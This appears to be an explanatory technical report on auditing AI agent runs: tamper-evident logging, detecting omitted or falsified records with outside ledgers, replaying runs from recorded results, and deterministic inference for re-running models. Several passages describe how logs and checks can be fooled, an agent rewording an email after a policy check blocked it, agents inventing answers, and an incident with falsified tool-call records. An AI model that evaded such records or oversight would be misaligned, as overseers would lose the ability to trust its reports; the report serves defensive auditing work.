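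The operator could also keep two versions of the log, one with A's message and one without, and give each reviewer a checkpoint that matches the version they will see, so both versions would pass. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed their system for a log keeper who is completely untrustworthy. They require everyone who receives a checkpoint to pass it on immediately to the auditors, who can then compare the checkpoints. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten logs forked in this way. Their checks caught none of them without a public checkpoint and all ten with one.

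### Proving that one event belongs

Someone who holds only the final hash of a chain can't check one event without the hashes or contents of everything after it. When a run is long, this is slow, and the operator may not want to hand over so much. A Merkle tree solves both problems. The system hashes each event, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash remains. This hash, called the root, serves as the checkpoint.

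Take the first eight events of the market run. To prove that event 7 is among them, the operator supplies the event and three hashes: the hash of event 8, the joint hash of events 5 and 6, and the joint hash of events 1 to 4. The reviewer:

1. hashes event 7 and combines the result with the hash of event 8;
2. combines that with the hash for events 5 and 6;
3. combines that with the hash for events 1 to 4, and compares the result with the lodged root.

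If the two match, event 7 was in the log when the operator lodged the root. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 2^20 events (about a million) needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. In Crosby and Wallach's comparison for a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a randomly chosen event belongs, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes.

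A tree also lets a reviewer check that a later version of the log only added to an earlier one. If the reviewer has the root for events 1 to 8 and the root for events 1 to 12, the operator supplies one more hash, covering events 9 to 12. Combining it with the older root should give the newer one. If the operator had removed event 7 before computing the newer root, no one could find a hash that combines with the older root to produce it.

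The best-known use of Merkle trees in logs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that prove a website's identity. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define the tree and both kinds of proof exactly in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, so an agent developer can use their definitions instead of inventing new ones. They also warn that a dishonest log could still show different versions to different people, a problem their document doesn't solve.

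These protections add little overhead for agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, which combines a chain, a tree and checkpoints, took a median of 48 microseconds per event, against 20 for plain logging, and stored 512 bytes per event instead of 272. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder was closing a batch and signing a checkpoint, which a production system could do in the background. These figures come from synthetic events, but a small test on recordings of a real coding agent showed the same pattern. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that chained recording handled about 44,600 events per second on one processor core, although it took 93 times as long as adding an entry to a plain list. A single model call usually takes far longer than either system needs to record it, so overhead isn't a good reason to leave a log unprotected.

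### What an intact log can still hide

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding harness called aider, covering the harness's own records, and then made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. This is to be expected, because the harness calculated the hash after making the false entry.

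*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a short proof that no improvement to a log's cryptography can show that the log is complete. Suppose that in one version of the market run, A never writes to B, and in another, A does but the recorder skips the message. The two logs are identical, and so are their hashes, signatures and checkpoints. Any procedure that reads only these must give the same answer for both runs, so it can't correctly confirm that the first log is complete without wrongly confirming the second. A reviewer needs evidence from outside the log to tell the two runs apart.

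Reading more carefully doesn't help much either. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. When the harness had left out a reply, neither of the two models tested could tell the record from a complete one.

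Omissions can be accidental. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The resulting records look complete, and the researchers noticed the problem only because they had kept a second record outside the harness.

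### Records the harness doesn't write

Dai and colleagues' second record, which they call a ledger, works because a harness has to call a model and act on a computer. One part of the ledger sits between the harness and the model and stores every request and reply. The other part logs every process that starts and every file that changes on the computer. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Anything only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's record, and anything only in the harness's record was invented or altered.

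In the strictest test of comparing the harness's record with the ledger of model traffic, the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An earlier test shows why the rules need trying out first. In that test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these were flagged for a harmless reason. The harness had recorded the run's last tool output, which it never sends back to the model, so the ledger didn't contain it.

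The harness can also pass false results to the model. In 11 runs, the researchers changed a failed software test to a passed one before the result reached either the model or the record, so the ledger of model traffic contained the same false result. The computer's own record of how the test process had ended revealed the change every time, which is a strong argument for recording both the model traffic and the computer's activity.

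An operator who runs both the harness and the ledger could rewrite both, so the ledger is only as trustworthy as whoever controls it. Model providers sometimes keep their own copies of calls, which can be compared with the ledger. When Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 calls, every one matched the ledger exactly. Other providers may differ, so an operator who wants to rely on such copies should find out before the run whether the provider keeps them, and for how long.

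All of these runs had a single agent and lasted at most seven minutes. The method should also work for a run like the market, where A's message would appear in the ledger twice, once in A's output and again in B's next input. But the ledger would have to record which agent made each call. Nobody seems to have measured how well the comparison works when many agents run for days.

Deployed systems also rarely have anything like this. Dai and colleagues had a language model inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. A second model, from another company, reached the same conclusion.

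Where a full ledger is impractical, an operator can still get a second record of the most important actions. *Auditable Claims* gives an invented example in which a company's agent sends documents by email. The agent's signed log passes its check and contains three emails, but the mail gateway, which all outgoing mail must pass through, delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The reviewer can't tell which happened unless the gateway also records which program sent each email. Before choosing a second record, an operator should check that it will identify the sender.

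A second record makes it much easier to disprove completeness than to prove it. If the agent definitely sent an email that the log doesn't contain, the log is incomplete. A perfect match between the two records shows that the log is complete only if no email could have bypassed the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that special hardware could eventually let an outsider confirm that the operator ran an unmodified recorder, but they haven't built this.

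### Comparing senders with receivers

Multi-agent runs are easier to check than single-agent runs in one respect, because the sender and the receiver should each have a record of every message. If each pair of agents numbers its messages and stores a hash of each one, a program can match the two transcripts and classify any mismatches.

- A message sent but never received may have got lost, or the receiver may not have opened it.
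- A message received but never sent points to a missing entry, a forged message or an unlogged channel.
- A message with different hashes at the two ends changed on the way.

The same method works for delegated tasks. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' format, the record of a delegated task includes the hash of the request event in the other agent's log. If someone later deletes that event from the orchestrator's log, the sub-agent's log still points to the missing event.

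How useful it is to compare the sender's and recipient's logs depends on who writes them. If one harness writes both, the comparison will catch accidents, but a dishonest operator can delete both records of a message. The comparison is much stronger when the agents belong to different organisations and each organisation keeps its own log, because both would have to cooperate to hide a message.

### Finding ordinary gaps

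Most missing events probably have dull causes. The table lists the common ones, with a test for each.

| Cause | What goes missing | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Restart or crash | Events not yet saved, and the results of calls in progress | Look for calls that start and never end, then check with the service that received them |
| Shortened text | The end of long inputs and outputs | Store the original length and hash before shortening, and compare |
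| Log cut off early | The last events of a run | Compare the event count and final hash with the checkpoint, and check that every transcript has a closing event |
| Background process | Work that continues after the tool call that started it has returned | Compare the computer's record of processes and file changes with the logged tool calls |
| Context compaction | The earlier text, if the harness overwrites it with the summary | Rebuild each model input from the previous one plus the new events, and flag any that shrinks without a logged compaction |
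| Messages outside the logged channel | Exchanges through shared files, caches or the network | Compare file and network records with the message log, and look for agents that know things no logged event could have told them |
| Refused replies and retries | Model output that the harness rejected | Compare the number of replies in the log with the provider's count |
| Storage failure | Whole stretches of time | Count events per hour and compare the quiet hours with another system's log |

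A restart can make one action look like two in the record, or two look like one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends the same payment instruction twice. The transcript shows two requests and two responses, but usually not whether the payment service carried out both, or whether the harness had saved the first response before it restarted. The payment service's records can show whether it carried out both if the repeated request used the same identifier as the first.

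A complete record also includes retries made when nothing has crashed. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), current tools rarely record retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as distinct stages. The paper describes an agent that rewrote an email after a policy check blocked it, then got a person's approval. A log with only the final email would make this look like a routine message. The paper proposes measuring the fraction of such stages that a log contains, which is more informative to a reviewer than the number of events.

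An operator can do many of these tests before the real run by performing known actions and checking which ones reach the log. For the market, the operator would send a message through every channel, leave a note in a shared file, start a background process, and stop the harness in the middle of a tool call. If 47 of 50 planted actions appear, the log captures about 94% of actions like those. The test doesn't cover channels the operator didn't think of, but the operator can find out why three actions are missing and fix the problem before the run.

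When a gap remains, the log should come with a note of where it is, how the operator found it, and which conclusions it affects. If the approval system's log for a given hour is missing, a reviewer shouldn't treat the lack of a recorded approval as proof that nobody approved an action in that hour. *Auditable Claims* would call that case undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failure. METR similarly disclosed that some transcripts from the July 2026 incident contained falsified records of tool calls and that its data had missed a small fraction of the relevant activity.

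## Replaying a run from recorded results

If the log has few gaps, an engineer can run the harness again using the recorded results instead of calling any models or tools. This recorded-result replay lets a reviewer check whether the code in the release package produces this run when given these model outputs, which nobody can establish just by reading the log.

### Why the harness can run without its models

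A harness is ordinary code apart from its calls to models and tools, so it usually does the same thing every time if it gets the same replies. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) states the resulting rule that if every input that could differ next time is recorded, the rest of the program can run again. Those inputs include the model's answers, because a model on a provider's servers can answer the same request differently even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness.

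To replay the market run from the earlier sections, the harness would start the market program with the opening balances and build seller A's first input. It would then take A's stored answer, post the price of 14, and do the same for the rest of the three rounds. At the end, the program would recalculate the balances. If the buyer is down 45 again, the stored answers and the market's code together account for the result. If the buyer is down only 43, something in the package did not come from the original run.

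A successful replay doesn't show that the models gave the recorded answers. An operator who changed A's proposal from 18 to 17 everywhere it appears would still have a log that replays without an error, so reviewers still need the comparison with outside records.

A full replay can't test a tool either, because the tool never runs. *Chronicle* demonstrates this with six small incidents in which a tool did something unsafe, such as sending too large a refund, and a corrected version of the tool blocked it. *Chronicle* made 192 small changes to the corrected tools and checked which ones its tests caught. Tests that took the model's decision from the record but ran the tool live caught 51, while tests that took everything from the record caught none. Most of the other 141 changes were impossible to catch because they had no effect on the recorded input. The incidents were simple and the models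 simulated, but in general a reviewer who wants to know whether a new safeguard would have stopped a harmful action has to run that safeguard live, preferably in a sandbox.

### Where the method comes from

Programmers developed replay because programs with several parallel processes are hard to debug. The usual way to find a fault is to run the program repeatedly and look more closely each time. With parallel processes, the timing changes from run to run, and a debugger changes it further, so the fault may disappear when someone looks for it. In the mid-1980s, LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey proposed Instant Replay. *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems* describes it as a method that recorded information while a program ran and used that information to reproduce the same execution later.

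*Execution replay and debugging* (Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux, 2000) distinguishes two approaches. Content-based replay stores the values that each process read and feeds them back. Ordering-based replay stores only the order in which the processes used shared data or received messages, and the program recomputes the values. Storing the values usually added too much overhead. One system produced a megabyte of records per second on a VAX 11/780, enough to change the behaviour being recorded. Programmers used content-based replay only for inputs that a program can't recompute, such as keyboard input and the time of day.

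A model's answer should be recorded as an input, like keyboard input. Storing it also takes comparatively little time and space, since *Chronicle* adds a median of 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per recorded call. *Good to Go* (2026) mentions two closer relatives of agent replay: rr, a debugger that records and replays whole programs, and the "cassettes" of stored web responses that developers use to test software without a network. A multi-agent replay needs the order of events as well as their contents.

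Ronsse and colleagues also explain that a replay reproduces everything above the recorder's chosen level of detail but gives no information about anything below it. Agent recorders mostly work at the level of model calls and tool calls. If a browsing tool contacted five websites to answer one call, the replay returns the tool's final answer but does not show the five visits.

### How SymTrace replays a run

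Luan and colleagues built a replay system called SymTrace for the three multi-agent frameworks described at the start, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. While a run is in progress, SymTrace intercepts each model call and tool call, passes it on to the real service, and stores the request and the reply. It leaves the framework's own scheduling alone. Afterwards it puts everything needed for a replay into a bundle:

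S = (T, s_0, c, G, O, R).

| Part | What it holds | In the market run |
|---|---|---|
| T | The task | Trade for three rounds |
| s_0 | The starting state, as far as the software represents it | Everyone's opening balance and instructions |
| c | The runtime configuration | Model names, settings and available tools |
| G | A graph of the events, with an arrow wherever one event supplied data to another or determined whether it happened | The "Prompted by" links, such as 7 → 8 |
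| O | The order in which the events occurred | 1, 2, …, 12 |
| R | For each model or tool call: its event, the full request, the settings and the reply | B's input at event 9, and B's answer |

The bundle needs O as well as G. For example, no arrow connects events 1 and 2, so only O shows that A posted first.

A replay then works as follows:

1. SymTrace restarts the original framework with T, s_0 and c.
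2. When the framework makes a model call or tool call, SymTrace holds it back and looks up the next record in R.
3. It compares the call's position and content with the record, after converting the content to a standard form.
4. If they differ, the replay stops and SymTrace reports the mismatch. It doesn't search further down the log for a record that fits.
5. If they match, the framework receives the stored reply and carries on. SymTrace also compares a hash of the resulting event with the original.
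6. At an event chosen in advance, SymTrace can add an instruction to the request and send it to the live model. Every later call is live too.

Steps 1 to 5 are recorded-result replay, and step 6 turns the replay into a branch. Suppose the market's developer wants to know whether a warning against price agreements would have stopped seller B. SymTrace would take events 1 to 8 from the record, add the warning to B's request at event 9, and call B's model. B would decide after the same two rounds and the same proposal as before. But if someone had reworded the messaging tool's description since the original run, A's first request would differ from the record, and the replay would stop at event 1.

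A replay should stop at a mismatch, because continuing gives an agent recorded responses to calls it didn't make. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) makes the same point about canned lists of responses, which need an explicit rule for calls that don't match. Tools differ in how strict they are. *Chronicle* only checks that each kind of call taken from the record happens as often as it did originally, so it doesn't detect when two calls of different kinds swap places. It also runs live any call that the developer forgot to mark. *NovaFabric* ends a replay with an error at any divergence unless the operator has switched on a permissive setting, so a reviewer should ask whether that setting was on.

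### How often the same failure came back

Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on 200 web tasks, 167 from the WebArena-Verified Hard benchmark and 33 from AssistantBench. Each framework attempted each task once, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. Human annotators marked the earliest event at which each failure took hold. The researchers then tried to reproduce each failure three times by rerunning the whole task, and three times by replaying the log up to the marked event and continuing live.

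A language model judged whether the same failure had returned. The new run had to go wrong through the same mechanism, not just fail the same task, and evidence in the log had to support the comparison.

| | Full rerun | Replay, then live |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reproduced the failure | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Failures reproduced in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

Across 1,608 attempts, SymTrace reused 6,159 events, and every one matched the hash of the original. Whatever kept replay below 100% therefore happened after the switch to live models or in the judging.

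One reason is that there was often little to replay. The attempts reused fewer than four events on average, and only two or three in 381 of the 536 cases. In those cases, replay raised the share of attempts that reproduced the failure by 9.80 percentage points over full reruns. The gain was 17.76 points where it reused four to eight events and 25.69 points where it reused nine or more. Luan and colleagues conclude that replay is especially suited to long tasks. That is plausible, but failures with a long lead-up may differ from the others in more than length. Long replays also have more chances of a mismatch, which these mostly short runs hardly test.

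The marked event also runs live. In one AG2 task, three attempts had identical histories but produced three different unsupported answers. In another task, Wikipedia answered the original request normally but rejected the one made after the replay because it had received too many requests. The researchers also rechecked 72 of the judge's verdicts and found five clear errors. In all five, the judge had missed a genuine reproduction, so the true reproduction rates are probably a little higher than the reported ones.

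The replays that didn't reproduce the failure seem to be scattered across the cases instead of coming from a group of runs that can't be replayed. If every replay had the same 80.78% chance of reproducing its failure, all three attempts would succeed in about 53% of cases, almost exactly the share in the table. The same calculation for full reruns gives 31%, well below the measured 41.42%, so some failures return in nearly every rerun and others only occasionally.

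### Repairs that were only luck

Luan and colleagues also examined how far luck explains successful repairs, by trying to repair all 536 failures in six ways.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun with no guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.73% |
| Branch at the last event, with general advice | 1 | 1.31% |
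| Branch at a random event, with general advice | 1 | 3.73% |
| Branch at a located event, with specific advice | 1 | 20.15% |

For the last method, software, rather than the annotators, located the event. Fixed rules flagged events that broke an instruction, repeated an earlier step, left an error unresolved or contradicted the agent's own plan. A language model confirmed or rejected each flag, and SymTrace branched at the first event with a high enough score. The added advice described the problem and the evidence for it, but never included the correct answer.

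Reflection and criticism did no better than trying again, which suggests that reruns succeeded more because the model was sampled again than because it corrected anything. Sampling again can also produce a failure where the original run succeeded. When the researchers reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

Some reruns succeeded without fixing the problem that made the original run fail. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. None of the agents got the weather data. After reflection or criticism, they admitted they couldn't work out the rate. The unguided rerun produced an answer of 30%, with an explanation that it was based on general historical patterns, and passed because 30% was correct.

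Most of the repairs behind the 20.15% probably came from choosing the right event, giving the right advice, or both, rather than from luck. The random branches give a rough idea of how often a single live continuation succeeds by chance, and their rate was far lower, at 3.73%. The experiment can't separate these two causes, because the random branches received only general advice. An individual repair may still be luck, since the benchmark accepts any correct answer, however the agent arrived at it. A developer could test this by branching from the same event several times with the advice and several times without it, then comparing the success rates.

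Shah describes another problem with this kind of test. Every model call after the branch also varies, so branching at a harmless early event can make a failed run succeed only because a later, decisive step is also rerun. Shah therefore looks for the latest step where retrying still changes how often the run ends badly. The method found the right step in artificial examples with a known cause, but Shah reports no such check on real agents.

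There are also reasons not to rely on the exact percentages in SymTrace's study. All the runs used one model, deepseek-v4-flash, through a hosted service, and the researchers couldn't confirm which version they were using. Other models may be more or less consistent in how they fail. In the full reruns, the agents were also told to return only an answer and a short note on what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged them from looking for that evidence.

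A more serious problem is that in two of the four failures the paper describes in detail, the harness had left a placeholder where the shopping site's address belonged. One agent tried to open the placeholder, got an error, and made up a refund amount. The other invented a list of products without opening anything. Advice can't help an agent read orders from a site it can't reach, and failures like these are likely to recur in every attempt. Luan and colleagues don't report how many of the 536 failures involved a missing address. If there were many, the reproduction rates are too high and the repair rates too low. The ranking seems more reliable than the rates, because branching at a located event did best on all three frameworks.

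### When a replay is valid

Luan and colleagues state four conditions for their guarantee:

1. The task, starting state, code and configuration are the same as in the original run.
2. Given the same state and the same replies, the harness always does the same thing.
3. The record contains everything that affected the run's state, including scheduling decisions.
4. The replay checks every request before it returns a stored reply.

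A branch also needs the outside world to be as it was at that point in the original run. This is often the hardest condition to meet, because a stored reply doesn't repeat the action behind it. If an agent ordered a book before the branch point, the replay returns "order placed", but the shop has no new order. An agent that then tries to cancel the order will fail for a reason that didn't exist in the original run. Of the 200 tasks in SymTrace's study, 70 required agents to change something, and the researchers kept every failure whether or not they could restore the state around it.

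To avoid the problem, the developer can choose a branch point that doesn't depend on earlier changes, reset the environment and carry out those changes again, or restore a saved copy. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores a copy of the agent's files. Each record refers to a saved version of the workspace, which the software restores without running any of the original commands. Developers can't restore a live website that belongs to somebody else, so a team that expects to branch should run its agents on its own copy of the site from the start.

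#### Clocks and random numbers

If the harness reads the time directly instead of through a recorded call, the replay gets a different time from the original run, and any request that includes it won't match its record. A replay program can ignore times, but this may hide a difference that matters, for example when an agent has to find the newest file. *ControlScope* (2026) avoids this problem by converting file times to a standard form but keeping the modification times that are relevant to the task.

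Random numbers can disrupt a replay more. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated phone, music and payment apps. They executed the agent's stored code again without calling its model. With the stated random seed, 42 of the 71 replays matched the original run's printed output, database changes and grade. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the difference came from login tokens, whose text depends on a randomly chosen expiry time. Among the 30 runs with at least two logins, the number that matched rose from one to 27.

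Replays with mismatched text usually still reached the right database and grade. Liu and Lu ran the remaining code for the 25 replays that had stopped because of a token, and 24 reached both. The other one ran out of time. Four other replays had matching text and grades but different data in their databases, so a reviewer who compared only the text and the grade would have accepted them.

Branches from two replays may go differently even if the replays' databases match. Liu and Lu replayed one run in two ways. Both replays passed every check and their checked records were identical, but the first used 20 different login tokens and the second used the same one each time. The researchers then added a short program that logged out and tried to use the first token again. In the first replay, the token still worked and the program created a playlist. In the second, logging out had cancelled the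 token, so the app rejected it. Liu and Lu note that SymTrace's stricter comparison of requests might have detected the difference, but they didn't test this.

#### Parallel agents

Agents that work in parallel can make their calls in a different order during the replay. Suppose seller B's first request reaches SymTrace before seller A's. Neither seller has seen the other's price, so the order makes no difference to them, but the replay stops because SymTrace checks the order without enforcing it. Ronsse and colleagues describe a remedy that uses Lamport's counter to hold each event back until every event with a lower number has finished. The sellers' first posts both have the number 1, so they could come in either order, while the buyer's decision would have to wait for both. *Chronicle* doesn't yet record parallel tool calls, which rules it out for many multi-agent systems.

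#### Changed software

New library versions can break a replay even if the team hasn't changed its own code. Two of the AppWorld replays failed the text comparison because Python had worded an error message differently, most likely because the original run had used another version of Python. That difference was harmless, but a library could also change how the harness shortens a long document, which would change the agent's next input. It is safest to save the complete software environment with the log. *NovaFabric* compares the environment before it runs anything and reports a mismatch with a dedicated exit code.

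### A checklist for telling playback from replay

Product descriptions use "replay" loosely. Jin and colleagues list "replayable traces" among Agentao's features, which could mean either playback or replay. *NovaFabric* offers several replay modes, only some of which run anything. Its mocked replay executes the program again and rejects records that contain no command to run, such as those imported from OpenTelemetry. Its intervention mode accepts those records and produces an altered version of events without executing anything, but it discloses this in the result.

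A reviewer can find out what a tool does by trying the following on a copy of the log.

| Test | Playback | Recorded-result replay |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the harness's code | Works as before | Can't start |
| Disconnect the network and remove the keys for the model provider | Works as before | Works as before, and if it fails, something was running live |
| Change a price in a stored answer, such as B's 13 to 12 | Shows 12, with the old final balances | Stops at the next request that mentions the price, or ends with new balances |
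| Delete one stored reply | Shows a gap or skips it | Stops at that call |
| Change a sentence in the agents' instructions | Makes no difference | Stops at the first request that contains the sentence |
| Ask for the requests it has just built | Has only the original ones | Produces a new set to compare with the originals |

If a hash chain protects the log, the edited copy should fail that check first, and the reviewer may have to switch the check off for the test. The harness can't replay a run from a log that contains only hashes of the replies, because it needs the replies themselves.

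If the tests show that the harness really runs, the operator should also be able to answer these questions:

- Which fields did the replay compare, and which did it ignore?
- Did the comparison include the final state of the environment, or only the text?
- Did the operator save that state before the grading program ran? In Liu and Lu's study, saving it afterwards would have reduced the number of matching replays from 68 to 58, because the grader changed which database the software read.
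- How many events came from the record before the first live call?
- If the run continued live, which files, accounts and websites did the operator restore, and to what point?

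## Running the models again

A recorded-result replay can't show whether the model named in the log wrote the recorded text, or whether the run would have ended differently without a particular message. To find out, a reviewer has to run the models again, and first needs to know how much the models' answers normally vary.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't prevent variation

A language model often produces different text from the same input, even at temperature 0. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the text should be the same each time.

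One reason is that each logit comes from a huge number of additions, and computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20. The result is 0, because the computer rounds away the 0.1. If the computer subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1.

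Thinking Machines Lab found that a model can give different outputs for the same input mainly because the batch size changes. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together, and its size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can't see. The software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches to keep the graphics processor (GPU) busy, and this changes the order of addition. Another common explanation is that a GPU's parallel calculations can finish in a different order each time, but a GPU that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time.

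These differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal scores. Every later token then depends on the changed text, so the answers can end up very different.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

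In a multi-agent run, a changed token in one agent's output can become part of another agent's input. If each of 500 model calls had a 1% chance of coming out differently, the chance of the whole run repeating exactly would be less than 1%. Luan and colleagues used temperature 0 throughout their study, but more than half of their reruns of successful runs failed. Some of those failures may have happened because websites responded differently.

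### Making the calculations independent of the batch

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size. In attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, standard software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, choosing the number of parts according to how much work the GPU has. The rewritten version fixes the size of the parts instead. If that size is 256, it always divides the 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232. When the company used these batch-invariant calculations, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

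Deterministic runs also took longer. A smaller model on one GPU needed 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with standard software, and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention calculation cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds.

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, now offer deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that one test produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials without the mode and only one with it. The mode slowed SGLang by about 34% on average with the two faster attention programs. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, which makes its random choice of tokens repeatable at temperatures above 0. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes vLLM's mode as a beta feature and lists the supported hardware and tested models.

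Neither mode works in every case. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared logits bit by bit while changing the batch, how the software split long prompts, and its reuse of earlier calculations. They also compared text processed in one pass with text generated token by token. For Llama 3.1 8B, three of four deterministic configurations matched every time. The fourth, SGLang with the attention program Triton, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between one-pass and token-by-token processing. For Gemma 3 4B, which isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, all four configurations had mismatches in every test.

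A mismatch in logits doesn't always change the chosen token, but it shows that the system isn't fully repeatable. Qin and colleagues also built their own serving program, with formal proofs that it is deterministic. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They note that a deterministic system can still give the same wrong answer every time.

Large models can slow down much more. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models of 30 and 70 billion parameters on four GPUs. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. Their system, which keeps the faster calculations but stops the batch from influencing which of them the software chooses, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of the batches, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant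 calculation.

Commercial providers have a further reason not to offer determinism. According to *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needs it can force the whole batch through slower calculations, which in one example cut throughput by 56%. A team that runs its own models can choose to accept the slowdown, and the extra time is probably worth it for a run that outsiders will examine. The team should first test its configuration by sending the same requests when the server is quiet and when it is busy. When Xin and colleagues did this with SGLang's standard mode, 33 of 1,319 answers to school maths problems changed.

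### What an outsider can't keep the same

When a model is available only through a provider's interface, the provider controls the hardware, the software and how requests are batched. An outsider can resend the logged input, but can't tell whether the same system is processing it.

Some providers change more than the batch. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists several changes a provider could make without telling anyone. The provider could store numbers less precisely to save money, replace the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), or add a system prompt (a set of instructions) that the user doesn't see. If the log lacks those instructions, a rerun through another service leaves them out too.

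A system can also change by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault at Anthropic that stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some services' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version. Agent runs depend heavily on tool calls, so a rerun through a different company could go wrong for reasons unrelated to the original agents.

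Pinning a version means requesting a specific, usually dated, release instead of a general name that the provider can point to a newer model. It prevents a planned upgrade from changing the model during an experiment, but many other things can still change. An operator who uses downloadable weights can get a stronger guarantee by recording a hash of the files.

| Property | Pinned version from a provider | Downloaded weights with a recorded hash |
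|---|---|---|
| Same weights | The reviewer has to trust the provider | The reviewer can check the hash |
| Same precision, serving software and hardware | Not secured | Only if the operator records them and the reviewer can reproduce them |
| Same hidden instructions and filters | Not secured | The operator controls them and can put them in the log |
| Same text at temperature 0 | Not secured | Only with a deterministic mode that works for that model and setup |
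| Future access | Until the provider retires or restricts the version | As long as somebody keeps a copy and has hardware to run it |

Once a provider retires a model version, a rerun with its successor shows how the successor behaves rather than the retired version. The same problem arises with models that are unreleased or offered only to selected customers. An operator who uses such models should therefore run any planned branches soon after the original run and keep the results for reviewers.

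### Checking logged text by recomputing it

A reviewer who has the model's weights can check the logged text without generating it again. The reviewer runs the model once over the original input and the logged answer to calculate the logits at every position. These show which tokens the model would have produced at each point, given the text before it. Processing existing text is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

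Karvonen and colleagues also make use of the random seed. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total. Someone who knows the seed can reproduce the noise and calculate, for each logged token,

δ = (ℓ[v] + T · g[v]) − (ℓ[t] + T · g[t]),

where t is the logged token, v is the token the reviewer's copy would have chosen, ℓ holds the logits, T is the temperature and g is the noise. If the two tokens are the same, δ is 0. This happened for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. Rounding usually causes only small gaps, so the reviewer averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from systems known to be honest.

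The researchers measured how well this check separates honest from altered systems on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, with false alarms limited to 1%. For a model whose weights had been compressed to 4-bit numbers, the check scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A subtler change, to the precision of the model's stored intermediate results, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the standard check could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the reviewer and the provider used the same setup, but not when the honest examples came from different kinds of GPU.

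If the seed is missing, a reviewer can still calculate how improbable the logged tokens are on average. Detecting some changes this way takes five to ten times more tokens than with the seed, and a dishonest provider can defeat the test by adjusting the temperature. At temperature 0 the reviewer doesn't need a seed, but a provider could run the right model only for requests at that temperature.

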